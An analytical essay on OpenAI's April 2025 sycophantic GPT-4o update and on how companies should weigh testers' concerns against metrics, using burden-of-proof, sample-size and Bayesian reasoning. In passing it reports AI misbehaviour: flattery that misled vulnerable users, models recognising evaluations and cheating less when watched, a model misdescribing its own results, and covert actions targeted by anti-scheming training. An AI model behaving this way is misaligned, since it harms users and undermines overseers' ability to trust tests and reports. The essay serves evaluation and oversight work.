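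None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

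Besides launching or dropping HH, the company could have held it for a few days and compared it with the existing model on prompts that invite flattery. Georgetown Law points to public datasets for testing sycophancy, but an off-the-shelf test might have missed this fault, because much of the research it describes checks whether a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, and HH's most obvious problem was gushing praise. A few hundred questions like the one about the cereal cafe would have been closer to what the testers had noticed, and writing them should not have taken long.

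### Two accounts of what the testers said

OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss sycophancy.

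If OpenAI's account is complete, the testers' objection was vague. A decision-maker who hears that a model feels slightly off doesn't know what to test or how serious the fault might be, and would have to ask for examples before acting. The lesson would be partly about reporting, since the objection would have been much harder to dismiss if the testers had saved a few bad conversations and named the pattern.

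The newspaper's version implies that at least some testers had already named the pattern as excessive validation. Reviewers can look for that behaviour in transcripts, and the company's Model Spec had a rule against it. If the newspaper is right, "subjective flags" is a misleading description, because the testers were in effect reporting a breach of the Model Spec. Better reports from the testers would not have helped much if the people deciding already had this information and still preferred the A/B results.

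Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI denies only that testers explicitly flagged sycophancy as part of hands-on testing, and a Slack channel is not a formal test report. The channel's members may never have passed on their conclusion, or they may have been discussing GPT-4o in general as well as HH. The reporters don't say who read the channel or whether anyone in it asked for a delay.

The two accounts may describe the same remarks, since excessive praise is a matter of tone. A manager who labels it "tone and style" will probably treat it as a question of taste, whereas labeling it "sycophancy" makes it a possible safety problem.

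Somebody at OpenAI probably had a clearer objection than "slightly off", since three employees independently mentioned the channel or at least agreed about it. But they spoke months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong, and people tend to remember a warning as clearer than it was once it has proved right. OpenAI wrote its account within a week, though it had an obvious interest in not appearing to have ignored a specific warning. How much of the objection reached the decision-makers is unknown.

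More of OpenAI's internal records may become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects. Dated messages from the Slack channel would show whether the testers had named the problem before 24 April, and who had seen their messages.

### How far this resembles Challenger

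On the Challenger call, engineers found themselves having to prove that the boosters would fail. Neither account of the GPT-4o update shows anyone telling a tester to prove harm, but we can infer from the outcome that the testers in effect carried the burden of proof. The launch side had not shown that HH was free of the fault, the testers had not shown that it would hurt anyone, and OpenAI released it.

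The people deciding may instead have thought the evidence favored launching, rather than finding it inconclusive, because they had good scores and happy users on one side and only an uneasy feeling on the other. If so, their mistake was misreading the A/B results. Giving the launch side the burden of proof would not have helped, because they would have thought it had met that burden.

OpenAI's account supports both readings. The phrase "based only on" suggests that testers needed more than an impression to stop a launch. But OpenAI also says that it is responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, which suggests that it had treated users' approval as proof of quality.

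OpenAI's decision was easier to defend than NASA's in one respect. OpenAI had evidence of a benefit, because users had preferred HH, while NASA's managers had no evidence that a launch in the cold was safe. But Thiokol's engineers had at first persuaded their company to recommend a delay, and NASA would not have launched over that recommendation. OpenAI's testers had no comparable power, so the company could launch without changing their minds.

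The biggest difference from NASA's decision is that OpenAI could reverse its own. Staff monitored how people used the update, saw the problem in two days and began fixing it on the third. A company that can quickly reverse a launch can reasonably accept weaker evidence of safety than NASA should have accepted for a flight with seven people on board.

But this argument holds only if little harm happens before the rollback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update had a very large audience even in a few days. Restoring the old model doesn't help people who have already acted on bad advice.

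It also assumes that somebody will notice the fault. HH's flattery was so blatant that users mocked it in public. If the flattery had been milder, the ratings could have stayed high and users might never have complained, in which case OpenAI would not have rolled back the update.

Holding the update for several days would have kept some improvements from users for that long, which seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of finding out what the testers had noticed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and had expected this one to be fairly subtle. Neither account mentions a deadline that a short delay would have caused it to miss.

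### What the rollback restored

A rollback also needs a good version to return to. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was itself sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

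OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of its next main model, says that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the restored GPT-4o model. It adds that system prompts have a more limited effect than further training.

The company had an early sign of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. These emails make the April comparison look weaker still. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would only have shown whether HH was worse than a model that was already sycophantic.

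It is hard to say how much harm the April update did, because the reports tied to it are mostly conversations that users posted at the time. Georgetown Law describes one user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user said that after an hour the model was insisting he was a messenger from God. These replies are alarming, but we can't tell from them whether the users were sincere or what they did next.

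The most serious cases involve GPT-4o over a much longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. He began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March, before HH came out. Many of the other conversations were in the spring and summer, after OpenAI withdrew HH.

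The lawsuits also cover more than this update. The Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, called sycophancy a "design feature" of ChatGPT and alleged harms from the product in general. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state also alleges that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff. That allegation concerns the original launch in 2024, so it is not evidence about HH.

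Attributing all these harms to the April decision exaggerates what a hold would have prevented. If OpenAI had held HH, users would have kept GG, which also had the fault that the testers described in HH. Investigating their complaint might have led the company to examine the model it was already running, and that could have mattered more than whether HH launched.

### The promise to block on qualitative signals

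In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch if indirect measurements or qualitative signals pointed to behaviour problems, even when the A/B results looked good. Under this policy, OpenAI could have blocked the release of HH because of the testers' unease.

The other promises were less far-reaching. OpenAI said that it would:

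- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its earlier statement, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when it used feedback.

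OpenAI's main promise is strong, but it combines two different rules. The company said it would be "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals" and would also treat behaviour problems as blocking a launch. Under the first rule, a good enough A/B result could still outweigh testers' objections, while the second would require those who want to launch to answer any unresolved concern first. OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, who decides whether their concern is serious enough, or what would clear it.

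OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy in GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored models' answers to a fixed set of messages, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. A decision-maker with these figures would know much more than OpenAI's decision-makers did in April.

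OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it has some of the same problem as using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. If the training score resembles the one used in testing, a good test result partly shows that the model has learned to score well. OpenAI would still need expert testers to notice kinds of flattery that the score misses.

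OpenAI was also late to test for other behaviour it already worried about. In May it had named emotional over-reliance as a safety concern, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that its tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania did not exist when the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model launched. OpenAI later used these tests to compare that version with the one it released on 3 October.

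| Test (higher is better, maximum 1) | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores don't mean that the model failed in half or three-quarters of ordinary conversations. But in August, supporters of the launch could not have answered a tester's worry about emotional reliance with a result from either test. The company had made its May promise for that situation. Whether any tester raised such a worry is not public.

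By September 2026 some behaviour tests could formally stop a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that the model had to go through before staff could use it. The company also tested how the model handled emotional reliance among users under 18. Later that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. This is progress in making behaviour a reason to hold a model, but these holds rest on evaluations, and the promise of May 2025 also covered serious concerns that testers had no evaluation to support.

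OpenAI is not publicly known to have blocked a launch on its testers' impressions alone. This doesn't show that the company broke its promise to do so, since it may have held back updates without announcing them, or its testers may not have objected strongly to anything since. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had made the changes it described, and that the company had not disclosed who approved the April update or what results a model needed for release.

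In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. HH had done well on a very similar measure, so a tester who objected to another candidate like it would again be arguing against a gain the company badly wanted.

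## Checking what good test results can rule out

A good test result answers an objection only if the result would probably have been worse had the objector been right. OpenAI had good test results in April 2025, but the model it released flattered users. One lesson OpenAI drew was that staff should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing. Staff need some method for deciding when to doubt a metric, or this lesson becomes an excuse to ignore any metric they dislike.

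Anyone who hears "the metrics are good" can check whether the test measures the feared harm, whether it is large enough to find that harm, and whether a harmful model would have failed it. In the imaginary launch meeting, the product lead's scores don't measure whether the model agrees with nonsense, so they don't weaken the tester's objection. Real cases are often less obvious, because a metric like user approval seems to cover everything.

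### Does the test measure the feared harm?

User approval can reveal a fault only if users dislike it. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that many people like sycophancy, at least at first.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how 11 models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51 percent of cases.

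The same researchers then preregistered their hypotheses and ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. About half the chatbots took the user's side, and the rest did not.

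After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right", or one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger. But participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to come back. A product team that looked only at ratings and return visits would have picked the version that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

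The version that didn't flatter users disapproved of what they had done, so some of the preference for the flattering version may be because people dislike criticism rather than because they like flattery. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots and then choose one to continue with. One chatbot agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one argued back. The agreeable chatbot was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Nearly half chose one of the others, though, so an honest model can still win a popularity test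 if it is better in other ways.

Asking users whether answers were balanced may not reveal sycophancy. Fortune (2026) reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' Stanford experiments rated sycophantic and other answers as about equally objective. More specific questions work much better. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate chatbots for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. It reports a difference of 2.32 standard deviations between chatbots designed to be high and low in sycophancy, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. An ordinary update would differ less from its predecessor, but a company worried about sycophancy can still measure it directly instead of inferring it from thumbs-up ratings.

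The excitement ratings differed by only 0.46 standard deviations, while the ratings for uncritical agreement differed by 2.17. A test that measured only gushing language would therefore miss a calm model that agrees with everything.

To check this, the chair can ask the launch side which of these scores would have been worse if the tester were right. If nobody can name one, the scores have no bearing on her objection. If she objects that the model is sycophantic, the sycophancy may even have raised some of the scores.

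### Is the test large enough?

Suppose that the test does measure the right thing, and that it found no cases of harm. How common could the harm still be?

Let *p* be the share of conversations in which it occurs. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 percent:

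(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model has no failures in *n* independent tests, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on its true failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent.

If our tester had found nothing wrong in 200 conversations, the fault could still occur in up to 1.5 percent of them, or 15,000 a day on a service that handles a million conversations daily. If a trial with 10,000 users had found nothing wrong, the fault could still affect up to 0.03 percent of users, which would be 150,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

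The real bound is often higher than 3/*n*. If a harm depends mainly on who the user is, 10,000 conversations with 500 people are closer to 500 cases than to 10,000. If the graders notice only half the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The sample also has to resemble real use, which a set of prompts written in an office may not.

OpenAI now has a method that makes very large samples practical, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Staff take recent conversations with identifying details removed and replace the old model's last answer with a new one from the candidate model. Another model grades the new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for unknown ones. Before checking the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour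 would occur in 0.003 percent or more of ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, excluding a rate that high takes about 100,000 clean answers.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate this method can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For such rare harms, OpenAI still relies on people who deliberately try to provoke them.

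Often the harm already happens with the current model, and the objector fears that the update will make it more common. The company then has to compare two groups, or arms, of users, one for each version. The number of users it needs in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the versions are equally harmful (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a difference half as large takes about four times as many users.

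For a worked case, take the 0.07 percent of users in whose conversations OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania, and imagine an update that raises this to 0.10 percent. The second figure is invented. Then

*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.0016985 / 0.0003² ≈ 148,000

in each arm, or nearly 300,000 users altogether. The rise sounds tiny, but among 500 million users it would mean another 150,000 people.

If the company runs the test with 10,000 users in each arm, it should expect about seven affected users with the old version and ten with the new. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap of three, so the test has only about an 11 percent chance of detecting the rise. But the same test is large enough to detect a rise from 50 to 52 percent in the share of users who approve of the model, which takes about 9,800 users in each arm. An A/B test can therefore be large enough to check the launch side's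 claim but far too small to check the objector's. When someone reports "no significant increase in harm" from such a test, the chair should ask what increase it could have detected.

If a harm falls on few users, it helps to test that group separately. Suppose all the cases in the example come from 1 percent of users, so the rates within that group are 7 and 10 percent. A test on the group alone needs only about 1,350 people in each arm. Enrolling people in distress to see whether a new model makes them worse would be hard to defend, but staff can replay old conversations with such people, or write similar ones, and compare the two versions' answers. This measures the model's behaviour rather than its effect on the person, which is a real loss, though probably a smaller one than averaging the group in with all other users.

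Adding more users to a test does not make up for running it for too little time. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a neutral one. After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found the conversation more helpful. Over the three weeks, however, they reported less satisfaction with their social life away from the chatbot, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

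That difference is small (0.20 standard deviations), and the participants did not spend less time with other people. The researchers had also labelled this measure exploratory in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. But it is a good example of a harm that a one-session preference test would record as a benefit. About 400 people in each arm are enough to detect an effect of that size, so a company with millions of users has enough people for such a study and lacks only the weeks needed to run it.

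### Would a harmful model have failed?

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is sound if defective models usually pass too, even when the test measures the right behaviour in many cases. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pass should change our confidence in the model. The rule is easiest to follow with a count of models, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

Imagine 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 have a serious defect. The company's usual tests pass 95 percent of the defective models and 98 percent of the sound ones. So 95 defective and 882 sound models pass. Among the models that pass, the share with a defect is

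95 / (95 + 882) = 9.7 percent.

The risk was 10 percent before the tests. The launch side can truthfully report that the candidate passed them all, but the chair should be almost as worried as before.

Next, an expert tester tries the models that passed. She flags the ones that make her vaguely uneasy, which are 60 percent of the defective models (57) and 10 percent of the sound ones (about 88). Of the 145 flagged models, 57, or 39 percent, have the defect. Her unease changes the estimated chance of a defect about a hundred times as much as the whole set of tests did, because defective models provoke it six times as often as sound ones.

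How much weight a flag deserves depends on how often testers raise false alarms. If they flag half of all sound models, they flag 441 sound models that passed the tests, and a flagged model that passed has only an 11 percent chance of having a defect.

| What the chair knows | Defective models | Sound models | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The model passed the usual tests | 95 | 882 | 9.7% |
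| It passed, and a careful tester flagged it | 57 | 88 | 39% |
| It passed, and a tester who flags half of all sound models flagged it | 57 | 441 | 11% |
| It passed, and a careful tester did not flag it | 38 | 794 | 4.6% |

The calculation assumes that, among defective models and among sound ones, passing the tests doesn't change the chance of a flag. Combining flags from several testers requires a similar assumption that the flags are independent of each other. Two independent flags would raise the chance of a defect to about 80 percent, but if the second tester is repeating what she heard from the first, the chance stays at 39 percent.

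No company will know these rates exactly, but it could estimate them roughly from its own history by listing past candidates, whether testers flagged them, and which ones turned out to have a serious fault. The list won't show whether the models the company held back would have turned out to have one. Even so, a chair who knows that testers flagged two of the last twenty releases is much better placed than one who only remembers that testers always complain.

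A good result can even count against a model. Suppose that sycophantic candidates win an A/B test 70 percent of the time and sound ones 50 percent. A win then raises the chance of a defect from 10 to 13.5 percent. (These numbers are invented too, but the experiments on preference make the direction plausible.)

The most useful response to a flag is often a test for the suspected fault. Suppose 20 percent of defective models would pass the test, compared with 95 percent of sound ones. If the flagged model passes, the chance that it is defective falls from 39 to 12 percent, and if it fails, the chance rises to 91 percent. The launch side and the tester should both want this test because the result could support either side.

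Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on how well existing tests separate better from worse models. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency in ChatGPT changed by at least half between one GPT-5 model and the next. They compared these changes with the results of OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", difficult prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 7 of 13 cases, about as often as guessing would, while simulated deployment was right in 12.

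Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the prompts are meant to stress models, not to forecast rates. But OpenAI used them in launch decisions, and a chair would have had little reason to take an improved score to mean less misbehaviour after release. The simulation also made a bad mistake. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times in 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated setting and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

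### Models that recognise the test

When we rule out a defect because of good test results, we assume that the model behaves the same way with users as it did in the test. A defective model that can detect the test might behave well until release.

Suppose that a defective model recognises the targeted test above nine times in ten and then behaves perfectly. The share of defective models that pass would rise from 20 to 92 percent. If no tester has flagged a problem, a pass would then lower the chance of a defect from 10 percent to only 9.7 percent, instead of 2.3 percent. The targeted test would be no better than the usual tests.

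Current models are good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near the American level within months.

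A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. Searching a model's reasoning for remarks such as "this might be a test" therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises one.

It is less clear whether models act on this ability, and the evidence is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and its writer called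 it very tentative, but the fall for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

An older result is harder to interpret. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of these actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent. But the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent, and the researchers thought that this awareness probably caused part of the improvement. The rise is too small to explain most of the improvement, unless the model often recognised a test without saying so.

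Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, which is the opposite of what one would fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A model that misidentifies the purpose of a test may fail it and still behave acceptably with users, so supporters of a launch can reasonably question a bad score on the same grounds that an objector questions a good one.

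A chair needs to know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, not just how often the model recognises one. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to some concrete choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The simplest way to get that estimate is to run the same test with obvious signs of testing and with as few as possible, and compare the results.

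Models find it much harder to recognise tests based on real conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional tests as tests almost every time, but classified only 5.1 percent of simulated deployment traffic and 5.4 percent of real traffic as tests. A/B tests are also hard to recognise, because their users are real.

Sometimes a test gives no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The people deciding on a launch should treat such a test as missing rather than as a pass with a caveat.

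### What metrics do better than impressions

None of this is a reason to prefer impressions to numbers in general, because a test can be repeated. Another team can run the same prompts next week, or on last year's model, and see whether the result holds. Nobody can rerun the two days a tester spent with a candidate model, and her standards may have changed since she tried the previous one.

Metrics also often reveal errors in confident judgments. When peralice first saw Fable 5.2's results, the model seemed almost unbelievably honest, and the few runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, the grader was right. The model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code, and a reader who skimmed its explanations had believed them. Fluent models are good at leaving a favourable impression, so hands-on testing can miss problems that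 a checked score would catch.

Experts can correctly predict a model's behaviour and still be wrong about its effect on people. In a survey for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 84.7 percent of responses from 249 researchers correctly predicted that a chatbot like ChatGPT would be sycophantic. Yet when the paper discusses the ordinary chatbot in its experiment, it describes depolarising effects rather than a hardening of people's choices. So an objector who has shown that a model is sycophantic has not shown that it causes every harm people associate with sycophancy.

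Numbers are also harder to overrule by rank. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers could give Boisjoly's judgement about the soot as little weight as they chose, but a count of damaged seals at each temperature would have been the same whoever presented it. Testers who worry that a product team will outvote them would benefit from a good metric for the fault they have noticed, and they can develop one from incidents. When OpenAI staff used a long-running model internally in 2026, they saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access.

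Senior managers can still influence which results are presented at the meeting. Suppose an update changes nothing, and the company compares it with the old version on 20 independent measures at 5 percent significance. There is about a 40 percent chance that at least one measure will show a significant improvement by luck, and a manager who wants to launch can put that one on the first slide. Staff can prevent this by writing down before the test which measures will count and what result would be a failure. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, one of which failed. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

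## Choosing who must prove what, and how strongly

Better tests leave fewer launches in doubt, but a company still needs a rule for deciding the doubtful ones. It can make the objector prove harm, or make the launch side prove that the model is acceptably safe. It can ask the launch side to prove only that the new model is no worse than the current one. Or it can let launches go ahead until somebody raises a credible concern, which the launch side must then answer.

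### Four rules applied to one launch

Suppose a company wants to release an update to its chat model on Monday. The update has passed the usual tests, but a careful tester has flagged it and saved six conversations in which it praised plainly bad plans. Given the previous section's invented figures, there is a 39 percent chance of a serious defect. Nobody has tested for this fault. The company takes "proof of harm" to mean that a serious defect is more likely than not, and "acceptably safe" to mean a 95 percent chance that there is none.

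| Rule | Monday's update | When the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The objector proves harm | Goes out, because 39 percent is below 50 | Launch |
| The launch side proves acceptable safety | Waits, because 61 percent is below 95 | Hold |
| The launch side proves the model no worse than the current one | Waits, because nobody has compared the two on this fault | Hold |
| A credible concern shifts the burden to the launch side | Waits until the launch side has answered the six conversations | Launch if nobody has raised a credible concern, otherwise hold |

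Requiring the objector to prove harm takes little effort and never blocks a good update on a hunch. In this case, it also allows the release of an update that has about a 40% chance of having a serious defect.

A company that requires proof of acceptable safety to a 95 percent standard would have held this update even if the tester had said nothing, because the usual tests alone leave a 9.7 percent chance of a defect. For every release, including the many that worry nobody, the launch side would need further evidence, such as a careful tester who finds nothing wrong.

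Comparing the update with the current model is easier, because staff can give both the same prompts. But no test can show that two models are exactly equal, so the company has to state how much worse an update can be and still pass. If the current model praises bad plans in 10 percent of answers and the company will accept up to 12, it needs about 3,500 answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of passing an equally good update. An update that is one percentage point worse would still pass more than a quarter of the time, so the model can slowly get worse over a series of updates that each pass. Comparing every update with the same older version would prevent that. An update can also pass because the current model is already flawed. In April 2025, OpenAI's HH could have passed by being no more sycophantic than GG, which was already too sycophantic.

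If a credible concern shifts the burden, the company can focus its effort on the launches that somebody is worried about. But a model can still launch with a fault that nobody notices or dares to mention. People will also argue about what counts as credible, and a strict enough standard would again require the tester to prove harm.

### How strong the proof should be

The right standard of proof depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model is defective. Launching now, instead of holding, is worth *B* if the model is sound and costs *H* if it is defective. The expected gain from launching is

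(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*.

Holding gains nothing and loses nothing, so the company should launch only if this is positive, which means

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a defect would do 20 times as much damage as a sound launch would do good, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. If the company can cut the damage to 3*B* by rolling the update back quickly, the threshold rises to 25 percent. Monday's update fails at both thresholds. To justify releasing it, the launch side would have to argue that *H* is less than about 1.6 times *B*.

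Lawyers have used the same reasoning for juries. *The Uncertainty of Proof*, following a 1968 article by John Kaplan, compares the expected harm of convicting an innocent person with that of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent.

A threshold of 4.8 percent requires the launch side to show a 95.2 percent chance that the model is sound, or, equivalently, the objector to show a 4.8 percent chance that it isn't. If everyone agreed on *p*, both requirements would produce the same decision. An objector can therefore carry the burden and still win if the standard is low enough. On the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly's side would have won even with the burden if a one-in-twenty risk of disaster had been enough to stop the launch and they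 had been able to show the 13 percent risk that statisticians later estimated.

In practice people don't agree on *p*. The tester may think it is 40 percent and the product lead 2 percent, with the threshold in between and no data to show who is right. Then the burden of proof matters again, because it determines whose estimate the company acts on until somebody finds out more.

(Nobody will know *B* and *H* exactly either. But only their ratio matters, and a group that can't agree whether a defect would be 3 or 20 times as bad as a sound launch would be good has at least discovered what it is arguing about.)

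### When a short delay is worth it

So far the only choices have been to launch the update or give it up. Doctors face a similar decision when they are unsure of a diagnosis, but they usually have a third option, which is to order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model from 1980 with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor does nothing. Above the higher one, she treats the disease without further investigation. Between the two, she orders a test.

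For a launch, suppose that a few days' delay costs *C* and buys a test that always gives the right answer. The company then releases the update if it is sound and drops it if it isn't, which is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *C*. This is better than launching now whenever *pH* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *H*,

and better than abandoning the update whenever *p* < 1 − *C*/*B*.

If the delay causes a loss equal to 5 percent of the benefit and *H* is 20*B*, waiting for the test is the best choice whenever the chance of a defect is between 0.25 and 95 percent. When *H* is 3*B*, the range still starts at only 1.7 percent. For Monday's update, with *H* at 3*B*, launching now has an expected value of −0.56*B*, compared with +0.56*B* for waiting for the test.

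Few real tests are decisive, though. For example, 20 percent of defective models pass the targeted test from the previous section. If Monday's update passes it, the chance of a defect falls to 12 percent. That is low enough to launch when quick rollback has put the threshold at 25 percent, but far too high when the threshold is 4.8 percent. At the lower threshold, the company would hold the update whatever the result, so the delay could not change its decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about patients, that a test is useful only if its result is likely to affect their treatment. Before agreeing to a delay, the chair can ask both sides what result would change their minds. If neither can name one, the company needs a better test.

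Irreversible steps need a stricter standard because *H* keeps growing after the company discovers its mistake. Suppose a company can release a model now or wait a month, and either way it will know by then whether the model is defective. A month of use is worth one unit if the model is sound and does three units of harm if it isn't. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it after the month, so *H* is 3 and the threshold is 25 percent. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy and run it. If those copies stay in use for two years, *H* is 72 and the threshold is 1.4 percent.

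Defenders of open release can reply that outsiders with the weights will find and fix faults, and that similar weights may already be public. Both would lower *H*. But a mistaken release is permanent, while a mistaken hold delays release by only a month in this case. During that month, the company can offer the model through its own servers, which gives it some of the benefit and much of the evidence.

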